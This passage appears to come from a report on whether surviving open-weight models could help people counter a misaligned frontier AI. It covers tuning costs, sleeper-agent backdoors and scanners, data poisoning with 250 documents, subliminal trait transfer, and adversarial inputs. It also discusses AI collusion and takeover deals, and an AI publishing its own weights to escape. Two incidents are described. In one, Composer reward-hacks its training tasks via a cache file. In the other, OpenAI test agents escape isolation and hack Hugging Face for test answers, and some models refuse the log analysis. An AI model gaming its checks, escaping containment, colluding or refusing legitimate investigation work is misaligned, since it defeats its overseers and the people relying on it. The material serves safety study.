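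If all eight attempts fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the task. With a success rate of 0.1% per attempt, that happens more than 99% of the time. People would need tasks that the model solves only some of the time, and a checker that is hard to fool.

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes how the company, which makes software for programmers, produces such tasks for its own models. An AI agent deletes a feature from a working program, and the model in training has to restore it. The program's existing tests check the result. The model sometimes found a way round the task, in one case by finding a leftover cache file and working out part of the deleted code from it. Cursor caught such cases with monitoring tools, but a smaller team might reward its model for cheating without noticing.

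Reinforcement learning also needs more computing infrastructure than imitation. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a system that can start more than 500 separate virtual computers a second in each cluster, where the model can write and test code. These run on ordinary processors, which a frontier system that controlled only AI chips might leave available. The work requires specialists too. When Cursor's engineers used a faster but less exact form of division in one part of the system, training broke down after roughly a hundred steps.

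### What Cursor gained from an open-weight model

To see how far tuning moves a model towards the frontier, we can calculate

share of the gap closed = (tuned score − original score) / (frontier score − original score)

A share of 0% means that tuning didn't help, and 100% means that the tuned model equals the best frontier model on that test.

Cursor built Composer 2 by training Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 further, first on a large dataset made up mostly of code, then with reinforcement learning on programming tasks. The table gives the results in percent. Composer 2 always ran in Cursor's own scaffold. For the other models on the two public tests, Cursor listed its own measurements and any scores from the developers or an official leaderboard.

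| Test | Scores used for the other models | Kimi K2.5 | Composer 2 | Best frontier model | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CursorBench | Cursor's | 36.0 | 61.3 | 63.9 | 91% |
| Terminal-Bench | Cursor's | 47.3 | 61.7 | 66.5 | 75% |
| Terminal-Bench | Published elsewhere | 50.8 | 61.7 | 77.3 | 41% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Cursor's | 65.1 | 73.7 | 76.8 | 74% |
| SWE-bench Multilingual | Published elsewhere | 73.0 | 73.7 | 77.8 | 15% |

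On SWE-bench Multilingual, a test of repairing software in several programming languages, the share falls from 74% to 15% when the other models' scores come from other sources. Kimi K2.5 scored 7.9 points lower in Cursor's scaffold than in Moonshot's tests, so most of Composer 2's 8.6-point gain in that scaffold may come from learning to use Cursor's tools. That is useful to anyone who works with the same tools, but it is a smaller achievement than a general improvement in programming ability.

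The most flattering result comes from CursorBench, which Cursor designed. Cursor took the tasks from its own engineers' work, and Composer's training was meant to resemble that work. Cursor argues that public tests are too easy to memorise and too unlike real programming. The typical CursorBench solution changes 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in the public tests of software repair. Even if Cursor is right, the 91% is probably a fair guide to work at Cursor but a poor one to work elsewhere.

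Composer 2.5 started from the same Kimi model and did better. Cursor reports 69.3% on Terminal-Bench, which tests work at a computer's command line, and 79.8% on SWE-bench Multilingual. The best frontier scores it lists are 82.7% and 80.5%. Measured from Moonshot's scores for Kimi, Composer 2.5 closed 58% of the gap on the first test and 91% on the second, even though the frontier models were newer than those in the table. These results have some outside support, since Artificial Analysis ranked Composer 2.5 third on its index of coding agents, according to deeplearning.ai's *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*.

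This fine-tuning took a lot of computing power, however. Cursor says that 85% of the computing power behind Composer 2.5 went into the training that followed the Kimi base, which is about 5.7 times Moonshot's share. People without a large supply of chips could not repeat it, though they might get part of the benefit with much less computing power.

Another measure, compute-equivalent gain, helps to show whether such training uses compute efficiently. It is the factor by which a developer would have had to increase the original training compute to get the same improvement. Tuning that used 1% as much compute as the original training and had a compute-equivalent gain of 5 would be very efficient. Composer 2.5 took about 6.7 times as much compute in total as its base, Kimi. A general model trained with 6.7 times Kimi's compute might have improved just as much at coding and become better at everything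 else too. We can't tell from Composer's scores, because they don't include such a model.

Cursor describes Composer 2 as specialising entirely in coding, and the scores it reports are for software work, so they don't show whether the gains extend beyond programming. A model that became much better at repairing programs might be no better, or even worse, at diagnosing an illness.

Someone who finds a disk with Kimi K2.5 on it would have none of Cursor's improvements, which the company keeps proprietary. Cursor may also stop working on such models. SpaceX bought the company in August 2026, and *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Engadget, 2026) reports that its product is now called Grok Build. *SpaceX-Owned Cursor Weighs Dropping the Chinese AI Models* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cursor told Congress it would explore phasing out Chinese open-weight models. Cursor is training its next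 model, which is much larger, from scratch with SpaceX's AI division, using ten times as much total computing power. That choice suggests that Cursor expected more from a new base than from more tuning.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss more dangerous

Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to estimate how dangerous a skilled attacker could make them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who could not train such a model from scratch but had experts, good training software and a budget of millions of dollars for chips. The researchers fine-tuned the larger model, gpt-oss-120b, for biology and for hacking. People resisting a misaligned system would have different aims from an attacker but would face much the same technical problem.

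For biology, the team trained gpt-oss with reinforcement learning while it browsed the web. The training material included public question sets, datasets collected with experts, and laboratory protocols in which gpt-oss had to find errors that OpenAI's o3 model had inserted. The team also trained gpt-oss to stop refusing dangerous requests.

On OpenAI's four biology tests, the tuned model beat o3 by one point on practical laboratory knowledge and did worse on the other three. In outside tests by the nonprofit SecureBio, it did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than the open-weight DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. But most of the improvement in biology came from using the browser and no longer refusing to answer. The model still fell short of human experts at finding errors in protocols, despite training aimed at that skill.

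Tuning helped even less with hacking. The team trained the model on 264 puzzles in which a player has to break into a program or decode a hidden message. On harder, unseen puzzles, its score rose by less than the margin of error and stayed below o3's. The team also tested longer attacks on simulated networks. Without hints, the original model, the tuned model and o3 all scored zero, so the test was too hard to show a gap or how much of it tuning had closed.

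Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the failures to general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools and abandoned promising approaches too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively on such skills, so a few hundred more puzzles made little difference. Cursor may have gained more because it used far more computing power, trained on tasks closer to its tests, and added a long stage of training on code before reinforcement learning.

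More biology data might not have helped either. OpenAI had roughly halved some of the biology data in gpt-oss's original training, yet after similar tuning the model did about as well on biology as o4-mini, a comparable OpenAI model trained on the full amount. Wallace and colleagues infer that adding biology texts might not quickly improve an attacker's model by much.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's safety advisers reviewed the experiment and concluded that the tuned model had not reached "High" capability. OpenAI uses that label for models it considers able to add significantly to the risk of severe harm. OpenAI wanted to release gpt-oss, so it had an interest in that conclusion. The researchers list reasons why they might have underestimated what tuning could do, including small datasets and simple scaffolds. They also did not tune the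 rival open-weight models, which would probably have improved as well.

The models in this experiment are now old. Frontier models have since improved about as much as they did between GPT-4 and GPT-5, so the comparison with o3 is weak evidence about today's frontier. The small gain in hacking may be more relevant, because it suggests that tuning on a small set of tasks adds little to a model whose developer has already trained it heavily on similar skills.

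### Whether reinforcement learning adds abilities

Some researchers think reinforcement learning mainly makes a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find, a view Cursor summarises in its report on Composer 2. Others think it also lets the model find new ones. The way to tell is again to measure coverage, the share of tasks the model solves at least once.

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of solving each of 50 tasks and no chance of solving 50 others. Its average score is 10% and its coverage is 50%. If training raises its chance on each of the first 50 to 90%, its average score rises to 45% but its coverage stays at 50%. If training also gives it a 10% chance on each of 20 of the other 50, its average score rises to 47% and its coverage rises to 70%.

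Cursor found that Composer 2's average score and its best score from several attempts both rose during training. It concluded that the model was learning to reach more correct solutions and to choose better among them.

This evidence is weaker than it looks unless the number of attempts is very large. If a model has a 1% chance of solving a task, it has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If training raises the chance per attempt to 20%, the chance of at least one success rises to about 97%. The best result from 16 attempts can therefore improve greatly on a task the model could already solve before training. Cursor's finding does count against the stronger claim that reinforcement learning improves the average only by making a model's attempts less varied.

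For people short of computing power, the distinction often wouldn't matter. A model with a 0.1% chance of solving a task on each attempt needs about 693 attempts to have an even chance of solving it. If training raises the chance per attempt to 50%, it needs only one. Training also reduces the need to identify the right attempt afterwards. People need a reliable checker while they train the model, but they could later use it on similar tasks they can't check, though they would have to hope that the improvement carried over.

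The dispute matters more for tasks that only the frontier system can do. Kimi K3 never reached the last stage of the Chrome attacks in the British and American tests, so training that rewarded only complete attacks would have had no successes to reinforce. Trainers could also reward the earlier stages, hoping the model would gradually learn to complete the last one, but that would fail if reinforcement learning only makes existing abilities more reliable.

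### The missing teacher

Distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's answers, is often the easiest way to improve it, because experts would otherwise have to write thousands of example answers. Distillation can also teach a model methods developed after its release. OpenAI released o1-preview, an early model that reasoned at length before answering, seven weeks after Meta released Llama 3.1 405B. People who kept a copy of Llama could try to train it to reason in the same way, using answers from newer models.

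A hostile frontier system could cut off access to stronger closed models. If open-weight developers owe much of their progress to those models, their recent record is a poor guide to what people could achieve without them.

Anthropic has made the most detailed allegations of distillation. Its *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026) accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic accuses DeepSeek, other Chinese AI developers of 'industrial-scale' copying* gives Anthropic's breakdown: over 13 million exchanges by MiniMax, more than 3.4 million by Moonshot and over 150,000 by DeepSeek. Anthropic said the companies sought skills such as coding, tool use and step-by-step reasoning. When Anthropic released a new Claude model,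 MiniMax allegedly redirected almost half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

OpenAI had told Congress earlier that month that DeepSeek was copying its models too. *Are China's 'AI tigers' cheating?* (Liu, 2026) quotes Anthropic's claim that the Chinese companies' advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities taken from American models. Anthropic competes with these companies and has long argued for limits on selling them chips, so it has reasons to emphasise their dependence. The account figures could still be accurate, but outsiders can't check them.

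None of the three companies had replied publicly when TechInformed reported the allegations. The Chinese government responded later, after several American agencies issued a joint warning on 8 September. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) reports that a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson called the American claims groundless and defended distillation as a common practice that American companies use themselves. This defence only partly addresses Anthropic's complaint, since Anthropic accepts that distillation can be legitimate and objects to the fake accounts and the breach of its terms.

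When American officials suggested that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distillation, several independent experts pointed to the lack of evidence, and some credited Moonshot's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*). Just Security, by contrast, argues that the efficiency of earlier Chinese models did not come from engineering alone.

We can't tell from the number of exchanges how much difference they made. If each of Moonshot's 3.4 million exchanges produced 5,000 tokens, they would total 17 billion. A model like Kimi K2.5 might learn from 30 trillion tokens in its original training, nearly 1,800 times as many. But 17 billion tokens of good worked answers would be a very large dataset for fine-tuning, and might teach skills that are rare in ordinary text. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation*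 (2026) notes that neither the agencies nor Anthropic, which by then had accused seven Chinese developers, measured how much China's AI industry depends on distillation.

Open-weight developers also learn from closed companies in other ways. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) divides recent progress into three periods and finds that open-weight models took about half as long to catch up in each period as in the one before. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, who wrote the paper, think rivals identify a closed company's main advances, work out how it achieved them and repeat them, with distillation speeding up the process. A hostile frontier system could cut off this source of ideas too by concealing its discoveries. People might then fall behind faster than they do now, even if distillation matters little.

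People could still fine-tune models on answers saved from closed models before the crisis. They could also train smaller models on the outputs of the largest surviving open-weight models, which would help people whose machines can't run something like Kimi K3. This could bring a small model closer to the best surviving one, but it would not by itself bring the best one closer to the frontier.

A model can serve as its own teacher. When Composer 2.5 made a particular mistake in training, such as calling a tool that didn't exist, Cursor added a hint to the text just before the mistake. With the hint, the model gave the right action a higher probability. The training program then adjusted the weights to make that action more likely without the hint. Someone has to supply the hint, but the method doesn't require a stronger model to provide the answer.

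Reinforcement learning doesn't need a stronger model either, so losing the teacher would do the least damage in programming, mathematics and other fields with good automatic checks. Composer doesn't prove this, because if Moonshot did learn from Claude, the Kimi model that Cursor started with may already have contained some of what a stronger model can teach.

Training on another model's outputs also doesn't guarantee success. Wallace and colleagues used supervised fine-tuning to train gpt-oss on an early o3 version's successful attempts at hacking puzzles, but gpt-oss did not improve.

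### What a tuning run would take on surviving machines

Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per active parameter for each token, two to run the model and four to work out how to change the weights.

training operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × tokens

Suppose people train an adapter for GLM-5.2, which has 40 billion active parameters, on 10,000 examples of 4,000 tokens each, three times over. That takes about 2.9 × 10^19 operations. If an H100 performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, about 40% of its maximum, the run takes 20 chip-hours. Adapter training leaves the original weights fixed, which would reduce this a little, while a less efficient setup could increase it several times.

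Reinforcement learning takes more chip time because the model has to generate all the attempts it learns from. Suppose it makes 16 attempts at each of 10,000 tasks, and in each attempt it writes 10,000 tokens and reads another 40,000 from files and test results. The H200s in Nvidia's test generated about 70 tokens a second per chip, and at that speed the writing would take about 6,300 chip-hours. Updating the weights would take another 1,300, for a total of about 7,600.

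The table compares these two runs with two larger ones. The range that Wallace and colleagues assumed for their attacker starts at a million dollars, which would buy 500,000 chip-hours at Hyperstack's price of $2 an hour. The last row applies Cursor's 85% to a base model trained on 30 trillion tokens.

| Run | Chip-hours | Time on 8 chips | Time on 1,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adapter, 10,000 examples | 20 | 2.5 hours | about a minute |
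| Modest reinforcement learning | 7,600 | 40 days | 8 hours |
| Million-dollar budget | 500,000 | 7 years | 3 weeks |
| Composer 2.5 | 23 million | 320 years | 2.6 years |

These time estimates are optimistic, and they cover only a single successful run. Large groups of chips lose time waiting for each other, and trainers often have to abandon a run and start again. With 58,000 chips, 1% of the hardware outside the five largest owners, people could do as much arithmetic in 16 days as Composer 2.5 required. But they would need all of those chips at once, with enough of them in well-connected clusters.

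The chips used for fine-tuning can be spread across several sites. Cursor updated Composer's weights in one cluster and generated many of the attempts in others across the United States and Europe. After each update, those clusters downloaded only the changes, which came to a few gigabytes for a model with a trillion parameters. A 100-megabit connection can carry 5 gigabytes in about seven minutes. Scattered groups could contribute attempts if each had enough memory for the whole model, but they would depend on an internet connection that the frontier system might attack.

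Tuning would compete with other uses of the same chips. At 1.3 assistants per chip, a run of 500,000 chip-hours would displace 650,000 hours of an assistant's work. If the run made 10,000 assistants 10% more productive, the gain would make up for those hours in 27 days. If only 500 assistants did the kind of work that had improved, it would take a year and a half. People would therefore have good reason to tune models for common jobs first, and to use low-compute adapters for rare ones.

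Improving a model in every field would be much harder. If people's work fell equally into ten fields and a fine-tuning run closed 75% of the gap in one, the average gap would shrink by only 7.5%. Each of the other nine would need its own run, with new tasks and checkers, and nobody has a good automatic checker for political strategy or bedside medicine.

Any gain would also be temporary if the frontier system kept improving. Suppose fine-tuning closed 75% of an 8-point gap in general ability, or six points, which would be a remarkable result. At 14 points a year, the frontier system would restore the original gap in about five months.

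## Whether the assistants could be trusted

The estimates so far assume that a surviving model tries to do what its users ask. But someone could have tampered with it before its release, or it could have picked up unwanted traits from another model. The misaligned system could also mislead it or perhaps win it over.

### Hidden triggers

A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that a model shows only when a particular trigger appears in its input. A model with a backdoor might write sound code until a certain phrase appears in its prompt, then start adding security flaws. Ordinary tests are unlikely to include that phrase, so the model would pass them.

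In the best-known demonstration, published in 2024, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models, which they called sleeper agents, to behave well until a trigger appeared, such as the word "DEPLOYMENT" between two vertical bars. According to the survey *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), the hidden behaviour survived standard safety training and even adversarial training, in which trainers look for inputs that cause bad behaviour and teach the model to respond differently. Adversarial training sometimes only taught the model to recognise its trigger better, so the model looked safer than it was. The researchers planted these behaviours on purpose, so the experiment doesn't show how many released models have them.

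*Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) points out that the trigger can also be something ordinary, such as the current year. This is a particular problem for a reserve of old models, because a model saved in 2026 could pass every test until 2028 and then change its behaviour. Its owners could test it with false dates, but they would have to guess which date would trigger the change.

Researchers have since become better at finding backdoors. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) describes a scanner that relies on three common signs. A model with a backdoor tends to concentrate on the trigger and ignore the rest of the request. It often reproduces pieces of the data used to plant the backdoor. It also tends to react to incomplete versions of the trigger, so the scanner can work without the exact phrase. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise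 in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the scanner caught 36 of 41 models whose backdoors produced a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. With so few clean models tested, the true rate of false alarms could still be as high as 20%.

Suppose a model has a 10% chance of containing a backdoor. If the scanner misses 5 in 41 backdoors and never raises a false alarm, a clean result lowers that chance to about 1.3%. But Microsoft warns that the scanner works less well on backdoors with varied outputs and may be unable to detect some kinds. If half of all backdoors were of kinds it could not detect, a clean result would lower the chance only to about 6%. Microsoft tested the scanner only on models with up to 14 billion parameters, about a fiftieth of the size of GLM-5.2.

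Another method is to analyse the weights without running the model. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, used it to find part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors tested. However, the models were very small, and an attacker who knew about the method could defeat it. The method in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) found phrases close to the trigger, such as "deploy". None of them set off the backdoor, but they would give investigators a rough idea of where to look.

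People could also monitor a model's internal activity while it works. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes probes, simple programs that read this activity. In experiments with sleeper agents, which researchers had built with hidden backdoors, probes gave a higher warning score to a case of imminent bad behaviour than to a normal case more than 99% of the time. But a backdoor planted by a capable opponent might be harder to detect. Using probes requires access to the model's weights, so owners of open-weight models can use them but customers of closed models can't.

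### Poisoned training data

An attacker could plant a backdoor without access to a developer's computers, because developers collect much of their training data from the public web, where anyone can publish documents. People once assumed an attacker would have to control a certain percentage of the data, which would be very hard for the largest models.

Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that the number of documents needed to plant a backdoor stays nearly constant as models and their training data grow. They trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and planted documents that taught the models to write gibberish after a trigger phrase. The backdoor failed with 100 such documents but worked at every model size with 250, although the largest models had trained on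 more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. For the largest models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training data.

If the same number were enough for a model that trained on 30 trillion tokens, the poisoned text would make up about 14 of every billion training tokens. That is a long extrapolation, since the largest model in the experiment was less than 2% of the size of GLM-5.2. Writing gibberish is also much simpler than sabotage. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive the later training that turns a model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German.

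The number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data in fine-tuning too, even when the researchers increased the clean data from 1,000 examples to 100,000. People tuning a surviving model therefore couldn't count on a large dataset to dilute a few bad examples, and would need to know where their data came from.

The misaligned system could have planted documents only if it, or an earlier system with similar aims, was active while the developer was collecting training data. Criminals and governments could have done so at any time. Even if someone else planted a backdoor, the misaligned system could run the same scanners on the public weights, find the trigger and use it.

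### Traits inherited from another model

Developers often train one model on another's answers, which can pass on preferences as well as skills. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues gave a "teacher" model a liking for owls and had it write sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those sequences also came to prefer owls. The training data contained only numbers, so removing suspicious text would not have helped.

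This worked when teacher and student came from the same base model, but failed when, for example, GPT-4.1 taught a Qwen model. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (Tang, Anand and Paulo, 2026) summarises the original explanation. If two models start with the same weights, training the student to imitate the teacher's outputs moves the student's weights in much the same direction as the teacher's have already moved. The student can therefore pick up changes that have nothing to do with the text it is imitating.

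More worrying traits can spread the same way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever a request contained a woman's name. A student trained only on the teacher's number sequences answered in French for 23.5% of requests with women's names and for none with men's names, so it had partly inherited the backdoor. In another experiment, the teacher cheated at a chess game it couldn't win honestly. Its student tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for many possible next tokens, which reveal more than the finished text.

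Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (*Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, 2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of an adapter. It also usually disappeared when the model's standing instructions differed from those used in training. But Tang and colleagues found the effect after training all the weights of a small model, so full fine-tuning isn't a dependable defence.

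They also found some transfer between models with different origins, though it was much weaker. The table shows how often a student's preference rose above that of every comparison model, and by how much when it did.

| Teacher and student | Share of runs | Median rise in percentage points |
|---|---|---|
| Same model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, data in a different order | 47% | 6.0 |
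| Different starting weights and order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different architectures | 14% | 2.5 |

*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) found no transfer in either direction between Qwen and OLMo, another open-weight family. These experiments used numbers, but Tang and colleagues cite two studies in which preferences passed between model families through ordinary text, which can carry more hints.

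Anthropic alleges that Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers. If it did, hidden inheritance would be less likely because the two models have different bases, though Kimi could still have learned attitudes that Claude's answers expressed openly. The risk of hidden inheritance would be higher among groups that all ran GLM-5.2 and exchanged training examples, because their models would share a base and one corrupted copy could affect many others. The frontier system could also tune its own copy of GLM-5.2 and circulate training data from it, so it would be safer to refuse data from strangers even when it looked harmless.

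### Inputs designed to mislead

Anyone can download an open-weight model, so the misaligned frontier system could run private copies of GLM-5.2 and test inputs on them until it found some that led the model to a wrong conclusion. People couldn't do the same to that system, because they wouldn't have its weights.

A model's error rate on ordinary work is a poor guide to how it would do against inputs chosen by an opponent. Suppose GLM-5.2 calls a harmful program safe once in every million programs it checks. Its users might never notice, but an opponent that tested ten million programs in private would find about ten that fooled it, and could then keep using those. In practice the search would take fewer attempts, because someone with the weights can calculate how each part of an input affects the answer and adjust the input accordingly.

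An attacker doing this to a closed model has to send requests to its developer, who may notice the pattern, block the account and correct the model. In his talk *Powerful Open-Weight AI Models*, the AI safety researcher Stephen Casper explains that open-weight models have no such central protection. Nobody can reliably monitor how people use them.

Private fine-tuning would give people a version that the opponent had not studied. Some inputs the opponent had prepared for the original model would stop working, but others might still succeed, since an adapter with 0.5% as many parameters as the model leaves most of the model's behaviour unchanged. The opponent could also prepare inputs that fooled many differently tuned versions. If outsiders could query the private version, the opponent could study it too.

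Isolation protects a model by keeping hostile inputs away from it. Someone using an offline model to read a pump manual printed before the crisis would face little risk. But a model that analyses the opponent's software has to read what the opponent wrote. People could run it on a separate machine with no network connection and let it only write a report, leaving a person to decide what to do next, but the report could still mislead that person.

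They could also ask several unrelated models. If each of k models has a probability m of being fooled, independently of the others, and a shared weakness fools all of them with probability s, then

chance that all are fooled = s + (1 − s)m^k

With three models and m = 10%, the chance that all three fail is 0.1% if they share no weakness, and about 5.1% if s = 5%. However, requiring all three to agree means rejecting more harmless files. If each model independently rejects 10% of harmless files by mistake, about 27% will be rejected by at least one model.

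It is hard to tell how closely two models are related. Two companies may have tuned the same Qwen base, or trained different bases on answers from the same closed model. Different models also make many of the same mistakes, as Iyengar's AI judges did.

### Deals between AIs

In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, published a response to *AI 2027*, a scenario in which misaligned AI takes control of the world and kills everyone. Buterin thought humans could defend themselves better than the scenario allows, and wanted people to have AI on their own machines that was loyal to them. Kokotajlo (2025), who co-wrote the scenario, objected in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027* that in the scenario nobody learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone until it is too late.

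In the discussion that followed, Lukas Finnveden argued that several misaligned superintelligences would probably cooperate to overthrow humanity and divide the gains if there were no aligned one. A commenter, GideonF, replied that one of them might do better by siding with humans. For example, if three AIs would otherwise share everything equally, humans could offer one 80% to help defeat the other two.

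Suppose the AI values each share in proportion to its size, and the three AIs are certain to win if they work together. It would then prefer the humans' offer of 80% if it had more than a 42% chance of winning with them and receiving that share, since 42% of 80% is about the third it would get by siding with the other AIs. An AI that would be nearly as happy with 1% as with 80% would care much more about which side was more likely to win and keep its word, because either side could offer it enough.

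Thane Ruthenis argued that humans could not make a real deal with a superintelligence, because they could neither enforce it nor check that the AI meant to comply. If they asked the AI for tools to check this, he thought, it would supply faulty ones. Finnveden accepted that a deal between AIs wasn't certain, but doubted that humans would credibly offer a large part of all future resources.

People more hopeful about deals with humans point out that a single defector could expose all the other AIs. Humans also have courts and a record of keeping contracts, while an AI that is breaking the law to seize power gives its partners little reason to trust its promises. But the AIs could arrange for each to keep some power after the takeover, so that none had to rely on promises. Humans might also be unable to tell which AI was being truthful if the AIs accused one another.

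This argument was about superintelligences. A surviving copy of GLM-5.2 couldn't win the conflict for either side, so the frontier system would have little reason to offer it a third of the gains. Deceiving it would probably be easier than recruiting it. Collusion would be a greater concern with a large network of assistants that controlled important machines, particularly if they could communicate with the frontier system. The commenter abramdemski noted that even hundreds of AI companies would use similar methods and data, so their models might all go wrong in similar ways.

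People could test an assistant by sending it fake offers from the misaligned system and seeing whether it reported them. If it secretly accepted 1% of offers, 300 independent tests would have a 95% chance of catching it at least once. The tests would not catch an assistant that could tell a test from a real offer, or one that changed sides only when it saw a hidden trigger.

An assistant could also help the other side by doing poor work on the tasks that mattered most. Tom Davidson suggested comparing an AI's ideas with those of human experts. If each listed the 50 best ways to defend against a takeover, and the AI left out an excellent one that the experts had thought of, that would be some evidence of disloyalty. Kokotajlo doubted that enough people would agree on what such an omission meant. An omission by a surviving open-weight model would be especially hard to interpret, because the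 model might not have been good enough to think of the idea.

### Models that are not what they seem

An open-weight model might come from the misaligned system itself. Sean Goedecke, who writes about software and AI, argues in *Powerful AIs might escape containment by releasing themselves as open-weight models* that a powerful AI could publish its own weights under the name of an invented company. A frontier system is too large to hide on stolen computers for long. Goedecke guesses that Claude Mythos needs 20 or 30 of Nvidia's B300 chips, and their owner would notice if they stopped doing their normal work. But when a strong open-weight model appears, cloud companies compete to run it and users pay for the chips.

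Goedecke thinks the hardest step for the AI would be getting its own weights, which are very large and which laboratories guard closely. Its developer would probably recognise the model soon after release, but by then people everywhere would have copies. An unknown company releasing the model would not look very suspicious, since few people had heard of DeepSeek before its first releases.

No one has reported a misaligned system publishing its own weights, and a system trying to cut humans off from capable AI would have a strong reason not to. Publishing them would let humans study the system, test inputs on private copies and perhaps fine-tune it to work for them. The system would also lose its secrecy and create possible rivals. It would be safer for the system to release a weaker model built to mislead its users, or an altered version of a model they already trusted. Checksums can expose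 an altered copy of a known file, but they can't show who made a new model. According to Casper, researchers are still working on how to tell where an open-weight model came from and who last changed it.

### The value of old copies

A misaligned system can't have altered weights that someone saved offline before it existed. This is the main advantage of an old copy over any model that appears during the crisis, even one that scores well on tests. An old copy could still contain backdoors that people planted earlier, and the misaligned system could still feed it misleading inputs. The software that runs the model also needs to predate the system, because attackers can hide malicious code in the programs and files that come with the weights, as Microsoft notes.

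People would also have to decide how old an open-weight model had to be for them to trust it. The system may have been misaligned for months in its developer's laboratory before anyone noticed. An earlier model with similar aims could have written some of the training data for the open-weight models of its time. If investigators traced the misalignment to March, a model released in April would be suspect even if its developer had never heard of the misaligned system.

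Choosing an older model as a precaution means accepting a weaker one. If the best open-weight models improve about as fast as the frontier, which gains 14 points a year on Epoch's index, each extra month of age lowers a model's score by a little over one point. People could avoid deciding in advance how old a model to rely on by saving a new one every three months. If each were as large as Kimi K3, the four models saved each year would take up about 6 terabytes.

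People might then use the newest model for code they could test thoroughly, and an older one where they had to take the answer on trust. The older model could also review the newer one's work, although Suvarna and colleagues found that weak models often approve incorrect work.

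## What the assistants could do for countermeasures

A countermeasure is anything people do to detect, contain, resist or recover from a misaligned system. Surviving open-weight models would help with some countermeasures much more than with others. The best evidence so far comes from July 2026, when Hugging Face used an open-weight model to investigate a break-in by more capable AI agents.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

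OpenAI was testing how well GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model, which it had trained to be persistent and to work in groups, could hack. Both ran as agents in an isolated environment, with some safeguards switched off so the test would show their full ability. The agents found a way onto the internet, inferred that Hugging Face might store the answers to the test, and broke into its systems to get them. Up to 700 agents took part, according to ETN's *Hugging Face joutui torjumaan tekoälyhyökkäystä avoimella kielimallilla*.

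The agents reached Hugging Face's production systems on Saturday 11 July, and staff cut off their access on Monday 13 July. In *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, Dubach estimates that the whole campaign lasted about four and a half days, including about two and a half inside Hugging Face's systems.

Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI with raising the alarm. The company uses a language model to sort its security alerts, and several alerts that fitted together revealed the break-in. But according to the company's later technical timeline, as reported in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, several monitoring tools had picked up signs of the attack, and the alerts did not get the priority they deserved, so staff had no clear picture during the attack. Hugging Face has since changed its system so that a serious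 alert reaches someone within minutes on any day of the week.

To find out what the agents had done, staff then recovered records of about 17,600 actions and sent them to Anthropic's Claude Opus and Fable models, which "refused a large part of that work" (Forlini, 2026, *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets*). The records were full of real attack commands, and the models' guardrails could not distinguish someone investigating an attack from someone launching one.

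The team switched to GLM-5.2 on its own machines, in a 4-bit version whose weights need about 370 gigabytes of memory. Agents running on the model worked through the whole record, rebuilt the order of events, listed the passwords and keys that the intruders had touched, and separated real damage from decoys. They also helped decode data that the intruders had scrambled. A plain search of the logs had turned up only a quarter of the stolen secrets found after decoding. Hugging Face says the analysis took hours instead of the usual days.

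That claim is plausible. If a person needed one minute per action, 17,600 actions would take 293 hours, or almost four working days for a team of ten. But Hugging Face has not published a comparison with a team working without AI, and it has a commercial interest in showing that open models are useful.

The investigation found that the intruders had read five datasets containing test answers. They had not altered any of the public models, and the published software packages still matched their expected checksums.

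OpenAI learned of its own agents' role a week after the attack ended. On 27 June a monitoring tool had flagged odd behaviour in an earlier test, but the staff on call advised that the test did not need to be stopped. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted the company only as a customer worried about its data. Two days later a new alert led OpenAI's investigators to files that the agents had stored elsewhere, which contained Hugging Face credentials. Hugging Face confirmed on 20 July that it had already replaced two of the credentials. OpenAI announced its models' involvement the next day, and by 25 July it had stopped all training and inference with the research model.

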